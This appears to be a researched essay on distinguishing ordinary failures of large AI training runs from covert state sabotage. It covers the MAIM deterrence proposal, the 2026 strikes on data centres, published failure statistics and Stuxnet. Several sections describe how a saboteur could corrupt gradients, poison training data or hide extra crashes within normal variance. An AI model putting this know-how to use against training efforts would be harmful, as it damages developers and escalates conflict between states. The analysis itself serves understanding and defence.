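# Mistaking accidental AI training failures for foreign sabotage

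## The threat to sabotage AI projects and the ways to misjudge a failure

Large AI training runs break down often, usually because of faulty hardware or buggy software. A hostile state could also break one on purpose and make the damage look like a fault. The company whose run failed and the government behind it may then blame a foreign rival for an ordinary breakdown, or mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault and simply repair it, as Iran at first did with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged its uranium centrifuges. Telling the two apart became more important in 2025, when three authors proposed that states keep each other's AI ambitions in check by threatening sabotage.

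### Why a training run is a target

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers called weights. A training run produces these weights through weeks or months of computation on thousands of chips. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate small corrections to the weights (the gradients) and share them, so that the next step starts from the updated model.

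During training, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state. If a machine fails, engineers load the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since. They can also replay a stretch of training from a checkpoint to see whether a problem comes back. Checkpoints protect well against a sudden stop but less well against slow damage that nobody notices, because every copy saved after the damage began contains it too.

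The computation also needs a physical site, which is hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. They estimate that the Project Rainier site, which Anthropic and Amazon run in Indiana, holds the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. A rival can find such a site, estimate what it can do, and look for ways to degrade it through its chips, electricity, cooling water or data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* adds that data centres are hard to defend because they are big and cannot move, and hard to replace because they take a lot of money and labour to build.

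A project's exposure to sabotage depends on how much computation it needs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that if dangerous capabilities require large pre-training runs (the first and biggest stage of training), rivals could sabotage those runs fairly easily. But if a small amount of further training on an existing model is enough, rivals might get no early warning and have little chance to intervene.

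### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

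Their argument starts with a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that state succeeds and keeps control of the system, its rivals may find themselves at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the rivals have a reason to disable the project before it finishes. The three authors think the rivals also have the means, since sabotage is relatively easy and full protection is slow and enormously expensive. The racing state can foresee this, so it holds back. On this view, states don't need to negotiate a treaty first, because they only have to recognise the position they are already in.

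Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Espionage, such as spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run or making its chips fail more often. They put the theft of model weights here as well.
3. Overt cyberattack, such as deleting code or attacking a data centre or its power plant through computer networks.
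4. Physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that feed them.
5. Wider hostilities, such as a large attack on many data centres at once, or threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

At the second rung, attacks and faults become hard to tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine insiders, some of them acting under extortion, who tamper with weights or training data, and hackers who quietly degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly. They also list corrupting gradients, undermining cooling or power, and disrupting the software that handles faulty chips. In that last case, the damage would come from ordinary chip failures that the software no longer contained, so the attacker would hardly need to create new ones. Poisoning data may also take little effort. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a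 language model stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size.

The paper argues that attackers benefit because sabotage can resemble an ordinary training failure. Training is non-deterministic, meaning that two runs with the same data and settings can produce different results, and developers find the outcome hard to predict even when the software has no bugs. According to the paper, this gives "cover to many cyberattacks", some of which would leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble.

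The same authors argue that the escalation ladder, including each side's readiness to attack, should be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. This advice fits a missile strike better than covert corruption of a model's weights. A state can announce that it is willing to sabotage, but the victim of a covert attack still sees only a training run that went badly. Strategists disagree about whether deterrence can work under those conditions.

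MAIM is a proposal by private authors. Limited news searches in late 2026 found no government that had declared such a policy and no publicly confirmed case of a state covertly sabotaging a training run. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a covert attack that works as intended stays out of the news. Barnett and Scher, who analyse a similar arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage", think it may arise by default but are very unsure how likely or how stable it is. They cite precedents for states sabotaging each other's weapons projects, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against North Korea's. They consider it an open question whether leaders would do the same to a rival's AI companies in peacetime.

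### The open attacks of 2026

States attacked data centres in 2026, but openly and in wartime. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. According to ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026), Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. In September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amazon concluded that it could not restore customer data stored at two of the facilities and nowhere else.

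According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there, and Amazon declined to comment on the claim. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the Guards announced a further attack in July, this time with cruise missiles. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres in the region would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran made this threat openly, but as a party to a war. It did not offer to spare data centres if a rival gave up a bid for AI dominance.

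The second case came closer to AI training. On 8 October a Ukrainian drone attack set fire to a data centre at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Strikes on Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir followed within days. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) noted that the three sites house the company's three supercomputers, which it uses for AI training and other work. Computing specialists who spoke to the outlet T-invariant thought fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three machines. According to their account, which Meduza republished in *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), cleaning out the soot could take months and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years. This does not mean that a training run was in progress during the strikes.

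Kyiv presented these strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," President Volodymyr Zelensky said, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. He did not explicitly claim the strikes, but he left little doubt that Ukraine was responsible.

In each case, the cause was less clear to the public for about the first day. Amazon initially reported only that "objects" had hit one of its buildings and started a fire, and any link to the war was still uncertain (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). Yandex's cloud service at first acknowledged an "incident" and power supply problems but gave no cause (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*). Amazon blamed drones by the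 next day, and Yandex did so by 9 October, when it announced the damage at Sasovo and Kaluga (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). After the initial confusion, nobody seems to have mistaken the damage for a technical fault. The aim of the Sasovo attack remained uncertain because the data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry.

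These cases are weak evidence of how well a developer would recognise covert sabotage, because drones leave wreckage and both attackers wanted the other side to know why it was under attack. Help Net Security points out that intrusions into a data centre's networks or cooling controls leave less evidence of who acted. A saboteur on the second rung of the MAIM ladder would also have strong reasons to keep quiet.

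### Four outcomes and three errors

Suppose that in the sixth week of a training run the model stops improving, and restarting from a recent checkpoint does not help. The cause is either an accident or sabotage, and the investigators will judge it to be one or the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

| What really happened | Investigators judge it an accident | Investigators judge it sabotage |
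|---|---|---|
| Accident | Correct: engineers look for the fault and fix it | False alarm |
| Sabotage | Missed attack | Correct that there was an attack, though they may still blame the wrong party |

A false alarm occurs when investigators judge an accidental failure to be sabotage. If they also name a culprit, they accuse someone who did nothing, and the accused will see any retaliation as an unprovoked attack. The accused may then retaliate, starting a spiral in which each side sees the other's response as aggression.

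A missed attack is sabotage that investigators mistake for an accident. Engineers replace chips or rewrite software while the attacker keeps the access used to do the damage, and the next run may fail in the same way. The developer may also wrongly blame its own methods and abandon a design that worked.

The third error, in the bottom right corner of the table, is misidentification, which means blaming a real attack on the wrong party. Attribution is the judgement that an event was an attack, and of who carried it out, and investigators can be right about the attack but wrong about the attacker. The true culprit might be another state, a criminal group or an employee with a grievance. Misidentification can be as dangerous as a false alarm, and it may be harder to correct, because the victim has sound evidence of an attack and may give too much weight to the weaker evidence about who did it.

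Real verdicts are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Investigators may conclude that sabotage is possible, or likely, and leave a government to decide whether that is enough to act on. The more proof the government demands before it accuses anyone, the fewer false alarms it will raise and the more attacks it will miss. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires better evidence.

### Errors about a rival's progress

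A state can also misjudge how far a rival's project has advanced. Barnett and Scher see this as the central difficulty of deterrence by sabotage. Each state has to detect and respond to dangerous AI development within the other's "breakout time", the time a country would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. A state that overestimates its rival's progress may sabotage a harmless project, while one that underestimates it may wait until sabotage comes too late.

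Such estimates can differ widely even when outsiders openly discuss a country's AI industry. Sberbank, Yandex's main domestic competitor, says Russian developers trail the Americans and Chinese by six to nine months, according to The Free Press Journal. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university that puts the lag at as much as three to five years. The two sources may not be measuring quite the same thing, but the longer estimate is at least four times the shorter.

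Misjudging a rival's progress mainly affects whether a state decides to sabotage. Misjudging the cause of a failure happens later, when a developer on the other side has to explain a broken run. Better information about one may not help with the other. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it is creating new destabilising models, without revealing any secrets. Such a report might calm a state that feared a breakout, but it would not tell the developer why its run had failed.

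## How large training runs fail without an attacker

Large training runs fail so often that developers have automated most of the repairs. Since 2023, Meta, Google and ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) have published figures on these failures. Most failures stop the run at once and leave an error message. Others let the run continue while its results get worse, and covert sabotage would be hardest to distinguish from these.

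### Why one faulty chip can stop thousands

No chip in a training run can start the next step until all the chips have added their gradients together. If one chip fails, the rest have to wait while software or engineers replace the faulty machine, reconnect the whole group and restart it from the last checkpoint. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), which covers 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, sums up the problem as "one bad node spoils the bunch". A node is a server, and each one in those clusters held eight chips.

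A simple formula gives the effect of size. Suppose that N parts fail independently of each other, each at an average rate of λ failures per hour. The rates add up, so the cluster as a whole fails N × λ times an hour, and

mean time between failures = 1 / (N × λ).

Doubling the number of parts halves the average time between failures. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networking software for AI clusters, gives the example of a network link that fails once in five years. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so in a cluster with 100,000 such links, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes on average. Kokolis and colleagues found that this relationship held for real jobs on up to about 4,000 chips. According to *SPARe* (2026), their data confirm it for jobs on more than 32 chips.

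The best-known count of failures comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. Meta had planned 47 of these for maintenance and updates, and the other 419 were unexpected. That is an average of one unexpected failure every 3.1 hours. Other papers quote 2.78 hours because they also count the planned stops. Spread over all the chips, the unexpected failures come to about 0.00002 per chip per hour, or one per chip in almost six years. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, cites the same half-hour estimate.

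Two years later Meta published a second breakdown, for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

| Cause of the unexpected stop | Llama 3, 16,384 chips | Later job, about 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty processor chip | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Chip's high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
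| Devices on the server's internal links (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption (later job: also other numerical errors) | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Everything else | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

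The percentages here are calculated from the counts. The Llama 3 paper prints 30.1% for faulty chips, but its own count of 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.

The mix of causes changed a lot between the two jobs. Faulty processors fell from the most common cause to the fourth most common because Meta had fixed specific problems and become quicker to remove malfunctioning chips. PCIe failures rose from a negligible share to almost a fifth of the total, partly because a firmware bug locked some storage drives into read-only mode. This surge had an ordinary explanation, but it could have looked suspicious to an investigator who knew only the older figures. A new pattern of failures is therefore weak evidence of an attack, especially on new equipment.

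### How much failure rates vary

Failure rates vary as much as causes do. The later Meta job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, down from about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, at eight chips to a server. For Meta's research clusters, *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips, or about 24 failures per 1,000 servers per day. An older Meta run, for a model called OPT, had a similar rate, with more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 chips, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). At the low end, *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips, or roughly 2 to 3 failures per 1,000 servers per day.

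The highest of these rates is about ten times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because some teams count only hardware faults and others count every interruption. Different chips also contribute. *TrainMover* cites a finding that Nvidia's H100, the chip behind Llama 3, runs twice as long between failures as the older A100 in the research clusters. Much of the difference remains unexplained, so a developer can learn little from another company's average about whether its own failure rate is abnormal.

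The formula can also underestimate how often failures happen. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 chips should have a failure about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes at that size, almost three times as often. A cluster that big spreads over several buildings and needs extra layers of network switches, so it may have more parts per chip that can break. Its failures may also be less independent than the formula assumes.

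At this scale, the time spent restarting becomes the main problem. Just reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a full recovery took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves only eight minutes of each cycle for training, or 44%. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training. Google uses a similar method. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour, each of which delayed training by tens of seconds because the system continued with fewer chips.

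Crashes like these rarely puzzle anyone for long. In the Llama 3 run, only three interruptions in 54 days needed significant work by hand.

### Failures without an error message

Wan, Liu and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months of training jobs at ByteDance (*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025). In 72% of them, an error message or similar signal pointed to the fault. In another 17%, engineers stopped the job themselves to change the code or data. The remaining 11% were "implicit" failures, which give no clear sign of their source. Most were hangs, in which a job stops making progress without crashing. The rest were slowdowns and calculations that returned "not a number" (NaN), the result a computer gives when arithmetic has no valid answer.

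Failures without an error message take longer to explain. When there was an error message, ByteDance usually detected the problem within about a minute and located it in 2 to 15 minutes. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and a case of silent data corruption took more than eight hours of testing.

Better tools have made hangs easier to trace. Meta built one that tracks which chips are waiting for which others and follows the chain back to the server causing the delay. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Each analysis takes less than five seconds. But the tool only locates the server, and a sabotage investigation would also have to establish why it failed.

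Slowdowns are harder to interpret, because one slow chip holds back thousands of healthy ones and every measurement drops at once. According to *MCCL*, slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. The Llama 3 run's speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because midday heat affected the chips. Meta's engineers also saw the data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together. Hendrycks and colleagues list cooling and power among the possible targets of sabotage, but both fluctuate during normal training.

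The same symptom can also have different causes. Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents from a month of their larger jobs to either infrastructure (hardware and its supporting software) or the engineers' own training code. Infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs, but training code caused 41 of the 62 attempts to use memory that the program was not allowed to access. Of the four NaN cases, three came from infrastructure and one from code. If a failure appears just after a restart with new code, it is hard to tell whether the infrastructure or the code is responsible. Restarts are frequent, and one ByteDance job on 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days.

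Diagnostic tools sometimes cause problems. At ByteDance, one job slowed down because a diagnostic program had removed a setting that held the chips' speed constant. Anyone looking for tampering would have found a real change to the machines that no engineer had intended.

ByteDance also chooses not to find the exact cause of each failure, because thousands of chips would sit idle during the search. Its system may remove a group of eight machines even if only one or two are faulty. If every test comes back clean, the system treats the failure as a temporary glitch and restarts the job. Restarts of this kind resolved 23% of failures in 19 large jobs. Nobody established what had gone wrong in those cases, so if one had been an attack, the company's records would show it as a glitch.

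### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip produces a wrong result without triggering an error message. The usual cause is a small manufacturing defect that shows up only at certain temperatures, under heavy load or after long use. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out that training pushes chips hard enough to expose defects that factory tests would miss.

Silent data corruption happens regularly in large training runs. In the first *Gemini* report (2023), Google's engineers expected it to affect training every week or two. Meta blamed it for six of the 419 unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run, or one every nine days on average. In a later Meta run, engineers traced 37 stops caused by corruption or other numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a two-trillion-parameter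 model had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. These counts exclude corruption that nobody noticed.

Researchers used to study silent data corruption mainly by simulating errors. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, instead worked with 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they silently produced wrong results. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both at the same time, with identical data and settings. Their software fixed the order of every operation, so two healthy servers always produced exactly the same numbers, and any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

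They measured the damage at three levels:

1. **Single calculations.** After each block of calculations, they overwrote the faulty server's results with the correct ones, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 servers made errors in this test. On the worst, about 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, but on most the share was far below one in 10,000. The errors tended to come in bursts.
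2. **Gradients.** Here they let errors build up within a training step and then reset the weights before the next. Even in the worst case, the error was only 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.
3. **Whole training runs.** With no correction at all, the weights gradually drifted away from those of the healthy model. The loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are and is the main figure engineers watch, stayed practically the same. One server caused no drift at all for 450 steps and then began to.

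Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, or trained it further for a specific task, using six sets of questions. On most of the faulty servers, the model ended up about as accurate as on a healthy one, and its answers changed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. But for one set, the loss on one server rose sharply near the end of training. The resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy server's model got 91% right.

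These results may not generalize, because each experiment ran on a single server with a fairly small model. The faulty server did all the work, rather than the tiny share it would do in a large run, which probably made the damage easier to see. The provider's tests had also caught all 15 servers, and defects that escape such tests may behave differently. One server made errors at every step under light monitoring but only rarely under close monitoring, probably because the extra checks reduced the load on its chips.

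Investigators cannot take a normal loss curve as proof that the hardware is sound. The experiments also suggest that random errors of this kind usually do little harm, so a saboteur who only imitated a faulty chip might achieve nothing. Ruining a model reliably would probably require larger or more carefully aimed errors.

Most of the suspicious steps in Google's Gemini 2.5 training run were not corrupted by hardware. The system immediately repeated any step whose measurements looked odd and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps and found real hardware corruption in 6% of those, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. This method let Google identify a faulty chip within a few minutes, which had taken many hours in earlier runs. Other developers may have weaker tools. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic program caught only 70% of such faults at ByteDance.

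### Sudden jumps in training error

In a healthy run the loss falls fairly smoothly. Sometimes it suddenly jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. The loss may later come back down, or the model may never recover. A batch of bad data can cause a spike, and so can settings that make the model change too much at each step, numbers that grow too large for the computer's format, or a faulty chip.

How often loss spikes occur depends on the model and how a team trains it. Meta's engineers saw few spikes during the Llama 3 run and never had to intervene to get training back on course. Other teams have had more trouble, and they commonly respond by skipping the data that preceded a spike or adjusting the settings. Either response may get the run going again without showing whether the data, the settings or the hardware was at fault. Poisoned data could also cause a spike, and skipping that data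 would hide the evidence.

NaN results made up only 0.3% of ByteDance's incidents, but they took an average of 71 minutes to resolve, and up to two hours, even with the company's automated system. The most common type of error, which comes with a message from the chip's software, took an average of 93 seconds.

### One bug behind several symptoms

While training GPT-4.5, released in 2025, OpenAI ran into problems that seemed unrelated. The company was already stretching its systems. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who explained that no single cluster had enough computing power, so the company had to train across several at once. It also had to change how it tracked the run's state.

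Engineers then saw crashes and wrong results that came irregularly and were hard to reproduce on smaller systems. Different teams suspected different causes, including faulty hardware, corrupted data, mistakes in OpenAI's own code and bugs in outside software. They eventually traced the symptoms to a single bug in PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use. The bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers. According to ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5*, it appeared rarely but consistently throughout the run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that it set off a series of silent errors and took extensive debugging to isolate.

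Training programs use a summing function in so many places that one mistake in it can cause symptoms almost anywhere. Someone who expected sabotage might have taken the scattered symptoms for a coordinated attack on several systems. The opposite error is also possible, since a saboteur who tampered with a shared library could produce much the same pattern, and engineers might fix the bug without asking how it got there. The story comes from OpenAI's own staff and concerns a bug they found. Undetected bugs go unreported, so there is no good estimate of how common they are.

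*Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* repeats a similar story, which is only hearsay, that a rounding error slowed GPT-4's first training attempt. The mechanism is plausible. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so once a running total gets large enough, adding a small number to it changes nothing. A sum of many small gradients would then come out far too low. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out, an error that is always in the same direction adds up at every step.

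### Runs that end in disappointment

A run can also finish without any visible fault and still produce a model that disappoints its makers. GPT-4.5 shows how hard the cause can be to judge. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input text as it did for its earlier model GPT-4o, and ten times as much for output, and *GPT-4.5* argues that the model's quality did not justify the cost of running it. The torch.sum bug may have had nothing to do with that. The method may have reached its limits, or people may have expected too much.

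Persistent technical problems in training DeepSeek's R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips were the main reason for its delay, according to a Financial Times article by Olcott and Wu (2025), *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*. Olcott and Wu reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running the finished model.

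The Financial Times account of DeepSeek's delayed model rests on three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Many other outlets carried the story, but they add little independent support. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), for instance, relies on the Financial Times. Reportedly, Huawei sent engineers to help, but even with them on site DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* credits the Financial Times for this detail, while SiliconANGLE (2025) credits Reuters' sources.

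The available explanations are general. SiliconANGLE cites analysts who considered the Ascend chips unstable and the connections between them slower than Nvidia's. It also quotes Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that people regard Huawei's software as inferior. These weaknesses make an ordinary failure likely, but they are not findings from an investigation into the R2 run. The case was also politically charged, because China wanted to replace American technology and the failure showed how far it still had to go. A government that already expected sabotage could have blamed the same failure on it. DeepSeek was also new to training at this scale on Ascend chips, so it would have had few earlier runs to compare with.

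### Why the quiet failures are the ambiguous ones

An attacker who sabotages a training run by causing crashes can hide only a small number of them, and a small number does little damage. Suppose the failures in the Llama 3 run had been random and independent. A run with an average of 419 failures would typically vary by about 20 in either direction by chance (the square root of 419), so an attacker could have added 20 crashes without making the total look strange. But the run lost less than 10% of its time to all 466 interruptions, an average of at most about 17 minutes each. At that rate, 20 more would have delayed the 54-day run by less than six hours.

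This estimate is too favorable to the developer for two reasons. Real failures cluster, as they did on the seven servers in Meta's later job, so normal variation is wider and an attacker could cause more failures without standing out. Restarts also take up a larger share of time in bigger clusters. With a failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes of recovery, a 10% rise in failures would cut the useful share of time from 44% to 39%. Meta's and Google's newer recovery methods reduce that loss, and a developer with good records of its own would probably notice a lasting rise.

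An attacker who quietly corrupts a model does not face the same limit. One change can affect every later step, and engineers may not know when the damage started or which logs and checkpoints to trust. They may be unable to reproduce the fault, as is often the case with real silent corruption. The effect may also be no larger than the normal difference between two runs. A restart, a skipped batch of data or a new machine can make the symptom disappear before anyone has explained it.

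This ambiguity does not make sabotage likely. In every case above where engineers found the cause of a quiet failure, it was a faulty chip or a software mistake. Meta listed the cause as "unknown" for only seven of the 678 stops in its later job, although some of its other labels, such as "communication timeout", describe a symptom more than a cause.

The figures in the table below come from different companies and runs, so they are only roughly comparable. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured how often engineers mistake each type of failure for sabotage.

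| Type of failure | What engineers see | How often | Time to diagnose | Resemblance to covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of a chip, server or network link | The run stops, usually with an error message | Every 3.1 hours on 16,384 chips; every 18 minutes on about 100,000 | Usually 2–15 minutes | Low for a single crash; higher for a lasting rise in the rate |
| Hang | The run stops making progress without an error message | 10% of ByteDance's incidents | Seconds to find the machine with Meta's tool; over 1.5 hours by hand in one case | Moderate |
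| Slowdown | Training continues at lower speed | 0.8% of ByteDance's incidents | Varies; congestion lasts 72 minutes on average | Moderate |
| Silent data corruption | Often nothing; sometimes odd values or a jump in the loss | Noticed about every one to two weeks in runs from 2023 and 2024 | Minutes with Google's newer method; otherwise hours to days | High |
| Loss spike or NaN result | Training error jumps, or calculations return no valid number | Few spikes in the Llama 3 run; NaN in 0.3% of ByteDance's incidents | 71 minutes on average for NaN at ByteDance; no general figure for spikes | High |
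| Hidden software bug | Scattered crashes and wrong results that seem unrelated | Unknown | Long; no exact figure for the GPT-4.5 bug | High |
| Disappointing final model | The run finishes, but the model is worse than expected | Unknown | May never have a clear answer | Very high |

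## Sabotage that passed for ordinary failure

The best-documented attack that engineers mistook for a fault happened at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. It targeted machines that already broke often. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which announced it. AI training has no publicly known case on that scale, but there was a smaller one at ByteDance in 2024, where the suspect was an intern.

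### What happened at Natanz

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges were fragile. Up to 10% could fail in a year, according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, cited by Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* Iran often ran the machines below their intended speed to reduce the losses, and the Natanz plant's design let technicians replace a broken one quickly. The machines worked in linked groups of 164, called cascades, and 18 cascades made up a module.

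Stuxnet attacked the devices that control the speed of the centrifuges' motors. In the attack sequence that the security firm Symantec decoded, the malware sped the motors up for 15 minutes, returned them to normal and waited about 27 days. It then slowed them down for 50 minutes, restored the normal speed and waited another 27 days before starting again. The interference took up less than a thousandth of the time. Some of these attacks may have disrupted the machines without breaking them. During the attacks, the malware also switched off the warnings for changes in speed, and the operators' screens kept showing normal readings.

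IAEA inspectors saw the results without knowing the cause. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in module A26 were enriching uranium. By August the number had fallen to ten, and by November to six. Some time between then and late January 2010 the module had a major problem, and the inspectors' next report listed 11 of its cascades as disconnected. From these reports, Albright and colleagues infer that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the plant's peak of 8,692.

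Most of what outsiders know about the engineers' reaction comes from unnamed American officials whom David Sanger interviewed for The New York Times in 2012. They said the attack's planners wanted Iran to blame bad parts, poor engineering or incompetence. By their account, the early breakdowns baffled the engineers, and Iran dismissed some staff. Sanger also reported that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole cascades to look for sabotage. They came to trust their instruments so little that they posted people in the plant to watch the machines and radio back what they saw. The officials had reason to make their operation look clever, and Iran has not publicly confirmed these details.

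If Sanger's sources were right, some people at Natanz suspected sabotage rather than an ordinary fault, but did not find it. They had reason to be suspicious, because a foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with Turkish-made speed controllers at the site's pilot plant, according to Albright and colleagues. An engineer who knew about that would examine the parts, but they might have nothing wrong with them.

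In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus firm, found Stuxnet outside the Natanz plant, on a customer's computers in Iran. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the malware had to copy itself from computer to computer until somebody carried it in on a removable drive. This copying also spread it far beyond its target, which led to its exposure. If it had stayed inside Natanz, the engineers might have gone on replacing centrifuges for much longer.

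Iran temporarily stopped enriching uranium at the plant in mid-November without giving a reason. Officials then gave conflicting accounts. On 23 November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said Westerners had sent a virus "one year and several months ago" but Iranian vigilance had prevented any harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iran's enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges" with software installed in electronic parts. It remains unclear when Iran first realised the plant was under attack.

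Outside experts were still unsure of the cause after the malware had been found. In December 2010, three weeks after Ahmadinejad's admission, Albright and two colleagues were still considering ordinary explanations. Iran might have made or assembled the centrifuges in module A26 badly, or used parts made in Iran there for the first time. Both explanations had problems. An older module had run relatively well, poor workmanship would not explain why the newer machines took so long to fail, and there was no evidence for the theory about the parts. The case for Stuxnet also had a gap, because nobody could confirm that Natanz used the type of speed controller that the malware targeted. But the normal motor speed written into the code matched that of the IR-1 almost exactly. The three experts called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" and described their assessment as preliminary.

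### How much the attack delayed Iran

Sanger reported that internal American estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, but that other experts inside and outside the government doubted those estimates. The inspectors' figures give some support to these doubts. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when many of the centrifuges seem to have broken, and stayed at the higher level for months afterwards.

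Other figures suggest lasting trouble. Output remained far below what the centrifuges should have produced, and in August 2010 six cascades in module A26 were still out of use. From February to August, Iran also needed more uranium for each unit of enriched material than in the previous three months, which suggests the centrifuges were working less efficiently. Albright and colleagues do not know whether Stuxnet was responsible.

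The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on how much uranium Iran would have enriched without the attack. Managers at Natanz had the same problem during the attack, because a plant with rising output appears to be improving even if it should have done better. An AI developer whose new model beats the old one could overlook sabotage for the same reason.

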